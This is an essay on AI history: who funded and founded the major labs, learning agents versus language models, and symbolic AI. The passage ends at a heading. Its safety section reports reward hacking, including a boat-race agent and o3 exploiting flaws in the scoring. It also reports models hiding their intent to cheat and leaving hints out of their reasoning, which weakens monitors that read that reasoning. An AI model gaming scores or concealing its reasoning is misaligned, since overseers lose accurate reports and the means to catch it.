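Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most of the intellectual work people can do. Few investors took this seriously. *Book Review*, a Millicosm newsletter discussion of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, recounts that Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected such machines. There Legg introduced Hassabis to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who introduced them both to the investor Peter Thiel.

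Business Insider reports that Hassabis told the New York Times he had prepared for a year to meet Thiel. Thiel loved chess, so Hassabis talked to him about why good players value the bishop and the knight differently though both are worth the same number of points. Thiel later invested about $2.25 million. Hassabis would probably have found another way to meet Thiel without Yudkowsky's help, since he was willing to prepare for a year. Thiel would have been harder to replace. His fund owned 27 percent of DeepMind's shares when Google bought the company in January 2014, and Hassabis owned 21 percent, according to company records cited by Pulse Nigeria. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also worried about AI, mattered less than people often suppose. He wrote in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that he missed the first round and ended up with about 1 percent.

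*Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong that also discusses Mallaby's book, reports that Thiel had stopped investing by late 2012 and that a shortage of money led to the sale. Elon Musk, who had also invested, may have prompted Google's interest by boasting about DeepMind to Google co-founder Larry Page. Musk then made his own bid, but Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. The reviewer points out that OpenAI and Anthropic later raised enough money as independent companies, but this was after Google had reportedly paid $600 million for DeepMind, which made such companies look like better investments.

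DeepMind contributed little directly to language models. It became famous for programs that learned to play games, and according to the same review, it underrated scaling around 2019. Google already had a deep learning group, Google Brain, and most of the transformer's inventors worked at Google outside DeepMind. I think DeepMind affected the pace of language models mainly by alarming the people who went on to found OpenAI.

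### OpenAI as an answer to Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk to propose a new AI laboratory. He thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, but that who would own it was still undecided, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection compiled from court exhibits and OpenAI's own publications.

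*Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports Musk's testimony that OpenAI exists because Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life. He also testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI at the time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Musk said this eleven years later, while suing OpenAI and with a strong interest in presenting himself as its originator. The jury rejected his claims in May 2026 because he had sued too late, so its verdict does not settle whose account is right. Bloomberg Law describes the core claims as untested.

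The emails of 2015 and 2016 are better evidence because the founders wrote them before they fell out. In November 2015 Musk warned that a budget of $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside Google's and Facebook's. He suggested announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others did not provide. OpenAI said in a blog post covered by Fortune (2024) that it received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors in its years as a nonprofit. Together, that is roughly an eighth of the announced sum. Musk claims in his *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024) that he gave most of the money in the first several years. On OpenAI's figures, this could be true only if the other donors gave most of theirs later.

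Researchers gave up a lot of money to join OpenAI. Greg Brockman, another founder, told Musk in February 2016 that members of the founding team earned $275,000 a year plus some Y Combinator stock. Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million. DeepMind was also preparing large counteroffers on the day OpenAI announced itself. Altman wrote that the recruits were unmoved because DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. A purely commercial start-up would have had trouble hiring the same people at those salaries. But some recruits may have cared more about open research or working with Ilya Sutskever than about the dangers of AI.

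As a nonprofit, OpenAI could not keep up with the cost of hardware. In early 2016 Sutskever thought that ideas mattered more than large clusters of computers. By July 2017 he thought hardware limited what researchers could discover, and he estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 GPUs, while OpenAI had 600. He wanted 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year.

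The founders agreed that they needed a company that could raise more money, but disagreed about who should control it. Musk wanted to be chief executive with majority control, while Brockman and Sutskever wanted a guarantee that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk left in 2018. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in March 2019. Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it's not OK to 'loot a charity'* reports that OpenAI's lawyer called this arm critical for buying computing power and paying scientists. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019.

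A nonprofit OpenAI might still have afforded GPT-3's final training run, which cost perhaps $5 million to $10 million. In 2016, Microsoft had offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million. But a nonprofit could not have paid for the much larger models that followed. Musk testified that OpenAI relied on his connections with the heads of Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. The emails show Altman handling the terms of the 2016 deal, though Musk's name may well have got Microsoft's attention.

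If Musk had ignored Altman's email, other donors could have replaced much of his money. His help in recruiting Sutskever would have been harder to replace. But without OpenAI, Sutskever would probably have stayed at Google. He had already argued for big networks there, and Google had far more GPUs. Google's own research would then have been somewhat stronger.

### Anthropic's departure

At the end of 2020 Dario Amodei, who had helped lead the work on GPT-3, left OpenAI with several colleagues, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic. Amodei later told Lex Fridman that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive and that it is better to pursue your own with people you trust. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round of $124 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who later went to prison for fraud, led a second round of $580 million in 2022. Both men had said they were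 worried about risks from AI.

Anthropic was founded too late to affect whether companies would scale up language models. Its founding split an experienced group into two that could each build them, with separate investors and separate reasons not to fall behind.

### Did worrying about AI speed it up?

There is quite a strong case that concern about AI risk sped up AI development. Yudkowsky helped DeepMind find an investor in Thiel, fear of DeepMind helped motivate the founding of OpenAI, and disagreements within OpenAI led to Anthropic. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about AI risk, granted OpenAI $30 million, about a fifth of its nonprofit funding. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, though he was partly teasing a critic.

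However, someone who was part of the chain may still have been replaceable. Google, Facebook and Baidu all set up deep learning laboratories for ordinary commercial reasons before OpenAI existed. Worry about AI also slowed some releases. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months in 2019. Anthropic trained a first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it.

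An essay on an AI safety forum describes an imagined history without people worried about AI, in which Yudkowsky never influences anyone, Hinton never becomes concerned, and nobody founds DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. AlexNet and the transformer still arrive, but companies buy chips more slowly. In 2021 cloud providers quietly start selling text generators somewhat better than GPT-2. Businesses use them for help desks and procurement, and nobody calls them a step towards general AI. Developers reach GPT-3.5's level of training computation in 2025 and build models as big as GPT-4 in 2026, about three years later than in reality. Companies then notice that scaling works, spend billions, and mostly catch up with the real world by 2028, but with much less thought about safety.

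The essay acknowledges that a story is not evidence. One commenter thought that a world without Yudkowsky and similar writers would be only six months to a year behind, because the idea of thinking machines was already widespread. Engineers knew about the Turing test, science fiction, and Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. On this view, Yudkowsky's introductions were a catalyst, and other founders would have found other investors. A second commenter suggested that makers of companion chatbots would have discovered the value of larger models, because their users would want help with essays and homework.

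The author replied that Microsoft and Facebook might not have focused on language models at all, and that a technology can stagnate for decades when nobody is excited about it, as solar power did. This only partly convinces me. Solar power needed subsidies for a long time, whereas even weak text generators in the story save their users money. But Google's reluctance to scale beyond T5 supports the author's point that a company with enough money to build larger models may still see no reason to do so.

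The commenter who brought up companion chatbots also asked whether the story needs more than one change to history. It does, which makes it hard to tell what the people who feared extinction contributed. The story removes both Yudkowsky and three companies, and these are separate changes because a founder could have wanted to compete with Google without fearing extinction. The rapid catch-up is also doubtful. In the story, a model as big as GPT-4 costs a few million dollars in 2026 instead of $100 million or more. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, four years of progress cuts $100 million only to $25 million. The rest of the saving would have to come from better methods, which fewer people would have been working on.

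My guess is that concern about AI risk made capable language models arrive a few months to two years earlier, almost entirely through OpenAI. The effect was closer to a few months if someone else would have started a well-funded rival to Google anyway.

### ChatGPT and the unreleased chatbots

Other companies had already built capable chatbots when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had announced LaMDA, with up to 137 billion weights, in May 2021, and by June 2022 a Google engineer was publicly claiming it was sentient. Google allowed only limited public testing, partly because a chatbot that stated falsehoods could damage the reputation of the company's search engine. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, and Daniel De Freitas had worked on LaMDA. They left to found Character.AI and opened a chatbot to the public in September 2022, more than two months before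 ChatGPT.

ChatGPT also did little to extend what OpenAI's models could do. Developers could already pay to use similar models, and GPT-4, which was much stronger, had finished training that August. OpenAI's main additions were a free, simple way to talk to the model and further training to make it better at conversation. Analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users within two months. Google already had LaMDA, so it was able to announce Bard, a chatbot based on a smaller version of that model, about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release.

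Attention soon led to investment, as the table shows. The investment totals come from Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly statistical report, and the chip sales from Nvidia's accounts.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's investment in OpenAI | $1 billion (2019) | About $10 billion more, reportedly (January 2023) |
| Private investment in AI that generates text, images and so on | About $3 billion (2022) | $25 billion (2023) |
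| Private investment in all AI | $103 billion (2022) | $96 billion (2023) |
| Nvidia's sales to data centres | $15 billion (year to January 2023) | $47.5 billion (year to January 2024) |

Total private investment in AI fell in 2023, so at first investors were mostly moving money from other kinds of AI. According to press reports from October 2022, Microsoft was already negotiating its larger investment before ChatGPT came out. Chip sales are better evidence of a change in pace. Nvidia's data-centre sales had grown 41 percent in the year before ChatGPT. They then reached $47.5 billion in one year, which would have taken more than three years at the earlier rate.

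The release of ChatGPT probably brought that surge in spending forward by three to twelve months, and the models the spending paid for by a similar amount. If OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, it would still have had GPT-4 ready for 2023, and Anthropic, Google and Character.AI would still have had their chatbots. One of these products would probably have caught the public's attention within a year.

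ChatGPT may have affected who led the industry more than how fast it advanced. Roytburg puts OpenAI's value at roughly $730 billion by 2026. If Google had released LaMDA widely in 2021, people might now think of OpenAI as a research laboratory that sold its models to other companies.

### Followers and pioneers

Leading companies have recently been easy to replace. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, just over four months later, on 20 January 2025. OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning and kept most of its training method secret, so DeepSeek had to work out much of the method itself.

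Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best models by about four months. It also counted 17 changes of leader between February 2024 and June 2026, about one every seven weeks. Some of these changes may reflect only small differences in test scores. But if the leading company had vanished at any point in that period, its rivals would probably have matched its best model within months.

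The four-month lag in copying o1 is a poor guide to how long the world would have waited for another OpenAI if the company had not been founded in 2015. DeepSeek knew from OpenAI's announcement that longer reasoning improved a model's answers, and that more training of this kind improved them further. It also had strong language models to start from, thousands of chips and a market that would reward success. Altman and Musk had to persuade researchers to take large pay cuts for a goal that much of the field considered unrealistic.

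LaMDA and the first version of Claude are better evidence about how much pioneers mattered, because Google and Anthropic built them before ChatGPT showed how popular a chatbot could be. They suggest that without OpenAI, another company would have produced a similar chatbot within about a year. There is no similar evidence about OpenAI's decision to build GPT-3, because no other company is known to have been preparing a language model of that size at the time.

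## Could learning agents have come before language models?

One of OpenAI's largest training runs before GPT-3 produced a team of agents for the video game Dota 2. By April 2019, it had used about twice as much computation as Google's T5 would later that year. Many researchers then expected general AI to come from systems like this, which learn by acting and observing the results. Such agents did come first in narrow domains, and one beat a Go champion two years before GPT-1. It is less clear that an agent able to do many kinds of work could have arrived before language models.

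### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions in an environment, such as a game, and receives a number called a reward when it does well. Nobody shows it the correct move. Training makes an action more likely if it has tended to bring more reward.

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made DeepMind's name by applying this to old video games. Their agent received the picture on the screen, changes in the score and a list of possible actions, but no information about the rules. A convolutional network estimated how much future reward each action would bring. If action a in situation s earned a reward r and led to situation s′, training moved the estimate Q(s, a) towards

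r + γ × max Q(s′, a′),

where the last term is the estimated value of the best next action, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, the points for a brick first raise the value of the moment just before the ball hits it. Over many games, that value spreads back to the paddle movement that returned the ball. The agent also had to try actions it did not yet rate highly, so it moved entirely at random at first and one time in ten later on.

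The same design learned seven games, beating earlier learning programs on six and an expert human on three. But the researchers trained it from scratch for each game, so nothing it learned in Breakout could help it with Pong. Each training run lasted 10 million frames, or at least 46 hours of play.

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. AlphaGo had started by imitating human games and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat the earlier version 100–0, as Quanta Magazine (2017) reports. The earlier version had needed 30 million games over several months, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*. DeepMind (2017) described the new method as "no longer constrained by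 the limits of human knowledge", and the result made human examples seem unnecessary.

Go suits this method unusually well, though. A computer can simulate the game perfectly, and every game has a winner. An agent that plays a copy of itself wins about half the time, so it gets plenty of reward to learn from even as a beginner.

### Universe and Dota

OpenAI tried to extend the approach to everything people do on computers. In *Universe* (2016), it planned to train one agent on a thousand games and browser tasks, using the screen, keyboard and mouse as a person would, until the agent could quickly master unfamiliar ones. Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI at the time, argued in *Issue 19* (2016) of the newsletter Import AI that environments and computation were replacing static datasets as the main area of competition in AI.

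Only 100 of the first 1,000 Flash games had a usable reward, and OpenAI had to train a separate network to read scores off the screen. An agent learned a fast version of Pong in an hour, but agents struggled to learn some browser tasks by trial and error. They managed these by copying human demonstrations.

Universe's credits include Alec Radford, Ilya Sutskever, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, so several of the people who made language models succeed had worked on agents first.

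Learning agents did better at Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five fight over a map for about 45 minutes and an agent makes about 20,000 decisions. In April 2019 OpenAI's agents, called OpenAI Five, beat the world champions 2–0. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) puts the training computation at 770 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of GPT-3's. OpenAI (2019) counted about 45,000 years of play during training, compared with a little over three years for a person who played eight hours a day for ten years.

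A win is weak evidence of which of 20,000 decisions were good. Berner and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards for things like collecting resources, and found these important for training. They chose the rewards using their own knowledge of the game, so the system received human knowledge through rewards instead of examples.

OpenAI Five later won 99.4 percent of more than 7,000 public games, although people abandoned over 3,000 of them. But it could only play Dota, and only with 17 of the game's 117 characters. OpenAI had tried training with up to 25 characters. The agents reached about the top 5 percent of players with the added characters, but they were not improving fast enough to reach professional level before the championship match.

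### Why text came first

Shunyu Yao, who has built language agents since 2019, argues in *The Second Half* (2025) that researchers had worked on learning algorithms and environments while neglecting what an agent knows before it starts.

Suppose a task gives a reward only after k correct actions in a row, and the agent chooses correctly each time with probability p. Its chance of a reward is p^k. If the task takes ten actions, with one correct option out of 20 at each step, an agent choosing at random succeeds about once in 10 trillion attempts. At a million attempts a second, it would get a reward about once every four months. If prior knowledge raises p from 5 to 50 percent, the agent succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts.

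Researchers had already run into this problem in Atari games where rewards are rare, such as Montezuma's Revenge. Hosu and Rebedea got much better results by starting their agent from points that human players had reached (*Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, 2016). Quanta Magazine (2023) describes how robotics agents given prior knowledge learned skills they would never have learned without it.

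Text avoids this problem because the next word is always there to learn from, whatever the model predicts. People had also written down what they knew about booking flights, repairing programs and many other tasks, so a network that learned to predict their text picked up some of that knowledge without having to discover it by trial and error. GPT-3, trained with about five times the computation of OpenAI Five, could translate, answer questions and write stories.

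In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy calls the early work on game-playing agents a "misstep". He had worked on Universe's browser tasks, and now thinks nobody should have attempted them so early. An agent pressing keys at random would use a vast amount of computation and learn almost nothing, whereas agents built on language models can do such tasks.

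But training on text was not enough. In 2019 Yao used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2 to play text adventure games. The model took millions of steps to improve at one game, and the skill did not transfer to others. He thinks the remaining step was to let the model write out its thoughts before acting. It could then work out that a dungeon is dangerous, that it needs a weapon and that a locked chest might contain one.

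### How the two joined

From 2024, companies combined these ingredients on a large scale. They took a language model already trained on much of the web and gave it problems whose answers a computer could check, such as mathematics questions and programming tasks. The model wrote many attempts at each problem, and training made the reasoning in the successful ones more likely.

The results DeepSeek published in January 2025 show how much the starting model mattered. Before reinforcement learning, its base model answered 15.6 percent of the questions in an American mathematics competition correctly. With a 15.6 percent chance of success on a question, at least one of 16 attempts would be correct about 93 percent of the time, so reward was not scarce. Reinforcement learning without worked examples produced a model called R1-Zero, which scored 71 percent.

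*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with further imitation on a card game and a navigation task. Reinforcement learning carried over better to changed versions of both tasks, but it worked only after a round of imitation had taught the model to answer in the right format. In the same month that DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser through the screen, keyboard and mouse. Operator was close to what Universe was meant to produce eight years earlier, but it was built on a language model.

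### What agents would have needed to lead

For general agents to come first, researchers would have needed an environment varied enough to teach general skills, with rewards that an untrained agent could find. DeepMind probably came closest with a simulated world called XLand. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) generated landscapes automatically and combined simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere or seeing an opponent, into a huge number of games.

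The final agent, trained without human demonstrations, earned some reward in every test game where a person could earn any. It also did well at games that were not in its training, such as Capture the Flag. In one test, the agent had to reach a pyramid on a higher floor with no ramp leading up to it. It threw objects around until a slab came to rest against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place and walked up it.

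XLand also shows how much help such agents needed. The training program kept choosing tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard, and early on it rewarded agents for practising changes to their surroundings. Without these aids, the agents learned nothing useful. Earning some reward is also a low standard, since an agent had to satisfy its goal only for a moment. The movable objects came in just four shapes and three colours, so practice in XLand could not have taught an agent about things outside that world, such as invoices.

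Computation was a smaller obstacle, since training OpenAI Five had already taken more of it than training T5. OpenAI Five was mostly a single large LSTM, so agents did not need the transformer either. Algorithms were also improving. In 2022 OpenAI used about 70,000 hours of human video to teach an agent to play Minecraft, a game about mining and building. A year later, DreamerV3 learned to mine diamonds in the game without any human examples, by predicting the results of its actions and practising within those predictions. It still received a reward at each of 12 stages on the way to a diamond.

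Simulators are harder to replace. A game can easily be run millions of times, but nobody has an accurate simulator of an office with its colleagues and customers. An agent that works in an office also has to read, and the easiest way to teach it is with existing text. Even if language models had come five years later, the people building agents would probably have ended up training them on human writing. DeepMind did so in November 2025, when it built SIMA 2, an agent for three-dimensional games, around its language model Gemini.

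The order of commercial success could have changed more easily. If language models had stalled around 2018, investors might have funded robots and game-playing agents, and developers might have added language later so that people could give them instructions.

### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, think the advantage of human text is temporary. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that agents will gain superhuman abilities mainly from their own experience. They argue that imitation is a poor way to discover what no human knows, and that good human data are running out. Sutton illustrated the difference between learning from experience and imitating humans with a video of a baby exploring its toys (NUS News, *Experience beats knowledge*, 2025). The Decoder's *The next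 leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* links the argument to Sutton's "bitter lesson" of 2019, that methods relying on computation eventually beat those relying on human knowledge.

Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated roughly 100 million more through reinforcement learning. It supports their claim that further gains will come from agents learning from their own experience, but it too began with human work.

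*General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) goes further, arguing for using reward from the start. It tested language models on simple tasks, such as sorting, in obscure programming languages. The models struggled, which suggests that they had learned familiar code more than general methods. But the best performer, o1, was trained with reinforcement learning after ordinary pretraining, so the test does not show that ordinary pretraining is unnecessary.

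Animals are a natural counterexample because they learn without reading anything. Karpathy replies that evolution has already done their pretraining. A newborn zebra can run within minutes, without having learned to do so from reward. Patel objects that human DNA is far too small to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution must pass on mainly a way of learning rather than knowledge. Karpathy partly agrees, and would like to remove much of the memorised knowledge from language models while keeping their ability to solve problems.

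Go is a precedent for Silver and Sutton's view, since AlphaGo Zero learned without human games about a year and a half after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. But AlphaGo Zero was given the exact rules of Go, and most work has no equivalent set of rules. So far, reinforcement learning has had its broadest successes when applied to pretrained models.

### What the order changed for safety

Much of the earlier writing on AI risk imagined agents that pursue a reward without understanding what people meant by it. OpenAI found a small example in one of Universe's games, a boat race that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent drove in circles, hitting the same three targets while crashing and catching fire. It never finished the race but scored about 20 percent more than human players.

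Language models learned from enough human writing to have a rough grasp of what people mean, so a user can tell one to finish the race without wrecking the boat and it will interpret the request sensibly. Early chatbots also had little training in pursuing goals over long periods. Later, reasoning models wrote out their reasoning in ordinary language, whereas OpenAI Five's plans existed only as numbers in an LSTM. OpenAI researchers reported in March 2025 that a weaker model could catch a stronger one cheating on programming tasks far more often by reading its reasoning than by checking its actions alone.

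Reinforcement learning can erode these advantages. DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning, so when training R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced accuracy. When OpenAI's researchers penalised a model for writing about cheating, it learned to leave out the intention but kept cheating. In 2025, Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time, and R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

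Being able to recognise what people want does not stop a model from pursuing a high score either. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 had exploited flaws in the scoring in about 30 percent of its attempts at one set of research tasks. When METR asked whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions, o3 consistently answered no, whereas the agent in the boat race had no concept of the user's intentions.

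Reinforcement learning was also becoming a larger part of training. By DeepSeek's figures, R1's reinforcement learning cost about 5 percent as much as training its base model. In July 2025 xAI said it had used about as much computation on reinforcement learning as on pretraining for Grok 4. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that systems that move away from human data and human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. According to *Era of Experience* (2026), Silver had left DeepMind by March 2026 to build such systems at his own company, Ineffable Intelligence, whose first funding round was reportedly around $1 billion.

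## Could symbolic systems or brain emulations have led instead?

Learning agents lacked knowledge of the world, and language models eventually supplied it from text. From the 1960s to the 1980s, many AI researchers expected to supply it by hand, writing down what people know as rules that a computer could apply. A much smaller group later hoped to copy a human brain, including its knowledge. If either approach had worked early enough, general AI might have been built without deep learning.

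### Rules written by hand

An expert system is a program that applies rules collected from specialists. A very small medical one might have two:

1. If the patient has a fever and reddish spots, suspect measles.
2. If you suspect measles and the patient has never had the vaccine, order a blood test.

Suppose a nurse enters "fever", "reddish spots" and "no vaccine". These match the conditions of rule 1, so the program adds "suspect measles" to its list of facts. Rule 2 now applies, so the program orders the test. It continues until no rule adds anything new, and it can explain its advice by listing the rules it used. But it doesn't learn from its patients, so every improvement requires another interview with a specialist.

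The rules also fail outside the situations their writers had in mind. In a stock example from the 1980s, a medical system diagnoses a rusty car with measles because the user has reported reddish spots. A programmer could add a rule that cars do not catch measles, but people know endless rules of this kind without ever having been told them.

### Japan, DARPA and the Lisp machines

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry started the Fifth Generation project to build computers around logical inference instead of arithmetic. It cost ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and employed about 100 young engineers, according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* records five models of parallel machine, one with 512 processors. ICOT, the institute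 that ran the project, reports in *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* that programs ran dozens to hundreds of times as fast on these machines as on a single processor. The project's applications included legal reasoning and genetic data analysis.

People's judgments of the project depended on what they thought it was for. In June 1992 the New York Times reported that it had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japanese companies wanted (story reprinted by San José State University). The same month, *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992) called it an "outstanding success", though Bibel had shared the vision of its leader, Kazuhiro Fuchi, since 1979. *Japan's technology policy* (Nakamura and Shibuya, 1996) defended it as basic research that was never meant to make Japanese industry more competitive. Even on the most favorable account,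 the engineers had built fast machines for logic but still had to write down most of what the machines would reason about.

The American answer was Strategic Computing, the DARPA programme of the 1980s whose managers had struggled to judge the work they funded. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* describes it as a ten-year, billion-dollar effort that covered chips, computer designs and three military applications: an assistant for Air Force pilots, battle management software for the Navy and robotic vehicles for the Army. The pilot's assistant and the land vehicle did not succeed. *ARPA and SCI*, Gwern's review of the programme's history, suggests that many of its goals were premature. DARPA's Grand Challenges of the 2000s support this view, since they led to the first self-driving cars.

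Private companies also sold computers for symbolic AI. These Lisp machines were designed to run LISP, and many expert systems needed them. IEEE Spectrum attributes the collapse of the expert system market in the late 1980s to this dependence, because ordinary desktop computers were becoming much cheaper. But cheaper desktops should have helped anyone with a valuable set of rules, since a programmer could rewrite the rules for them. Some companies did this, and the results became ordinary business software. The price of Lisp machines is therefore a better explanation for their makers' failure than for why expert systems stayed narrow.

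### Cyc

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to give computers the common sense that expert systems lacked. He had already tried letting a program, EURISKO, find its own rules. It won a national tournament for designing fleets of imaginary spaceships in 1981, and again in 1982 after the organisers changed the tournament's rules. But EURISKO, like his earlier program for discovering mathematics, made a burst of discoveries and then stopped finding anything new. Lenat concluded that a program needed a great deal of knowledge before it could usefully learn more.

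Lenat (1995) gives examples of what his staff wrote down, such as that you have to be awake to eat, and that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), which Lenat wrote with the psychologist Gary Marcus, works through a question about a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? Cyc needs six rules to answer:

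- A daughter is one of a person's children.
- People love their children.
- A first step is a significant accomplishment.
- Anyone who sees an event knows who did what.
- People are happy when someone they love accomplishes something significant.
- Happy people smile.

To prove that the person is smiling, Cyc starts from the assumption that the person is not smiling. It combines the rules with the facts, two statements at a time, until it reaches a contradiction, which shows that the assumption is false. The steps also serve as an explanation, which language models cannot supply as reliably.

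Each rule is only usually true, though, so conclusions become less reliable as the chain of rules gets longer. If every step holds 99 percent of the time and the exceptions are independent, an argument of 100 steps holds only about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Cyc often produced arguments that long. It compared the arguments for and against a conclusion, which helped, but people had to write the rules for the opposing arguments too.

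By 2023 Cyc had taken 2,000 person-years of work. Liu's *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, estimates that it had accumulated 30 million rules and cost $200 million, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. The company behind Cyc was secretive and never tested it on public benchmarks, so outsiders could not measure how close it came to general intelligence. Cyc did have commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a search for insider trading in which Cyc inferred that two people knew each other because an organisational chart showed they had once sat next to each other.

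### Hardware, effort or knowledge?

Faster hardware would have helped general logical reasoning less than one might expect. If ten rules can apply at each step, each extra step multiplies the number of possible chains by ten, so a machine a million times as fast can search chains only six steps longer in the same time. Cyc's programmers avoided much of this search by writing over 1,100 specialised reasoning modules by hand. One stored the answers to questions about location in advance, so Cyc did not have to work out link by link that Austin is in the Milky Way.

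Lack of effort is a better explanation, but still a weak one. In 2001, Lenat estimated that a typical person's knowledge amounts to about 100 million rules. At about $7 a rule, writing that many would have cost roughly $670 million, less than DARPA spent on Strategic Computing. But Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams usually got less done in total because their work became less coherent.

The strongest evidence against Cyc comes from the forecasts of its founder, Lenat. In the early 1990s he expected Cyc to reach about 10 million facts around 1995 and then begin to learn faster by reading than from its staff. IEEE Spectrum counted 24.5 million rules in 2017, and people were still adding them. The two numbers are not fully comparable, because some of the later rules concerned particular customers' businesses. Still, Cyc had passed the size Lenat thought sufficient and had not started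 to teach itself.

Writing knowledge by hand can be efficient where the world is regular. Cyc's staff might have needed about 100 million rules to state, pair by pair, which of 10,000 kinds of living thing do not overlap. Instead, they imported the biological classification and added a single rule that two groups do not overlap unless one contains the other. Most common sense has no such classification to import, but a neural network can learn from text without one.

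### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) draws a general rule from failures like these. Building researchers' knowledge of a problem into a program helps at first, but progress then levels off, and eventually a general method that uses far more computation overtakes it. Sutton thinks researchers make this mistake because they plan as if computing power were fixed. If the computation a given sum buys doubles every two years, it grows less than threefold during a three-year project but about a thousandfold in 20 years.

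Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He objects to building in human discoveries, not to symbolic AI as a whole, as the chess example shows. The machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 searched through enormous numbers of positions, without a neural network and with little learning. Sutton recommends search and learning because both keep improving with more computation. But he chose his four examples with the results already known. All four also have a clear score, so they are weaker evidence about tasks where nobody can say exactly what a good answer is.

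Critics can also object that a method looks general and scalable partly because people have spent decades scaling it. This extends Hooker's hardware lottery from chips to money and skill. Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, describe how such an advantage grows. Researchers have software libraries for neural networks, years of practice in training them and a large audience for the results. Someone developing a different method for classifying images would start without any of these. Every year of work on the leading method makes it easier to use again and puts neglected methods further behind. They conclude that the only way to find out whether an alternative is better would be to invest as much in it.

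Researchers can overrate a new design. Transformers overtook convolutional networks at recognising images, but convolutional networks became competitive again when researchers gave them some of the same engineering improvements. In another branch of machine learning, a decade of apparent progress mostly disappeared once researchers allowed for the extra computation that newer methods had used. But both cases compare methods that learn from data, so they don't show that rules written by hand would have caught up.

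Symbolic AI was also once the favoured method. In the 1980s it had government programmes on two continents, its own programming languages and its own computers. If early investment were enough to lock in a technology, neural networks would not have displaced it. DARPA's speech contests of the late 1980s, in which statistical models beat hand-written rules, are a fairer test of the methods than anything after 2012, because all the teams were competing for the same grants and none had GPUs. Japan may also have tested whether government funding could speed up neural networks. *Fifth Generation Computer*, an encyclopedia article, reports that in the 1990s the trade ministry went on to fund a neural network project at a similar level to its earlier symbolic AI programme. If so, government funding was not enough to bring about deep learning early either.

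### Symbolic tools beside neural networks

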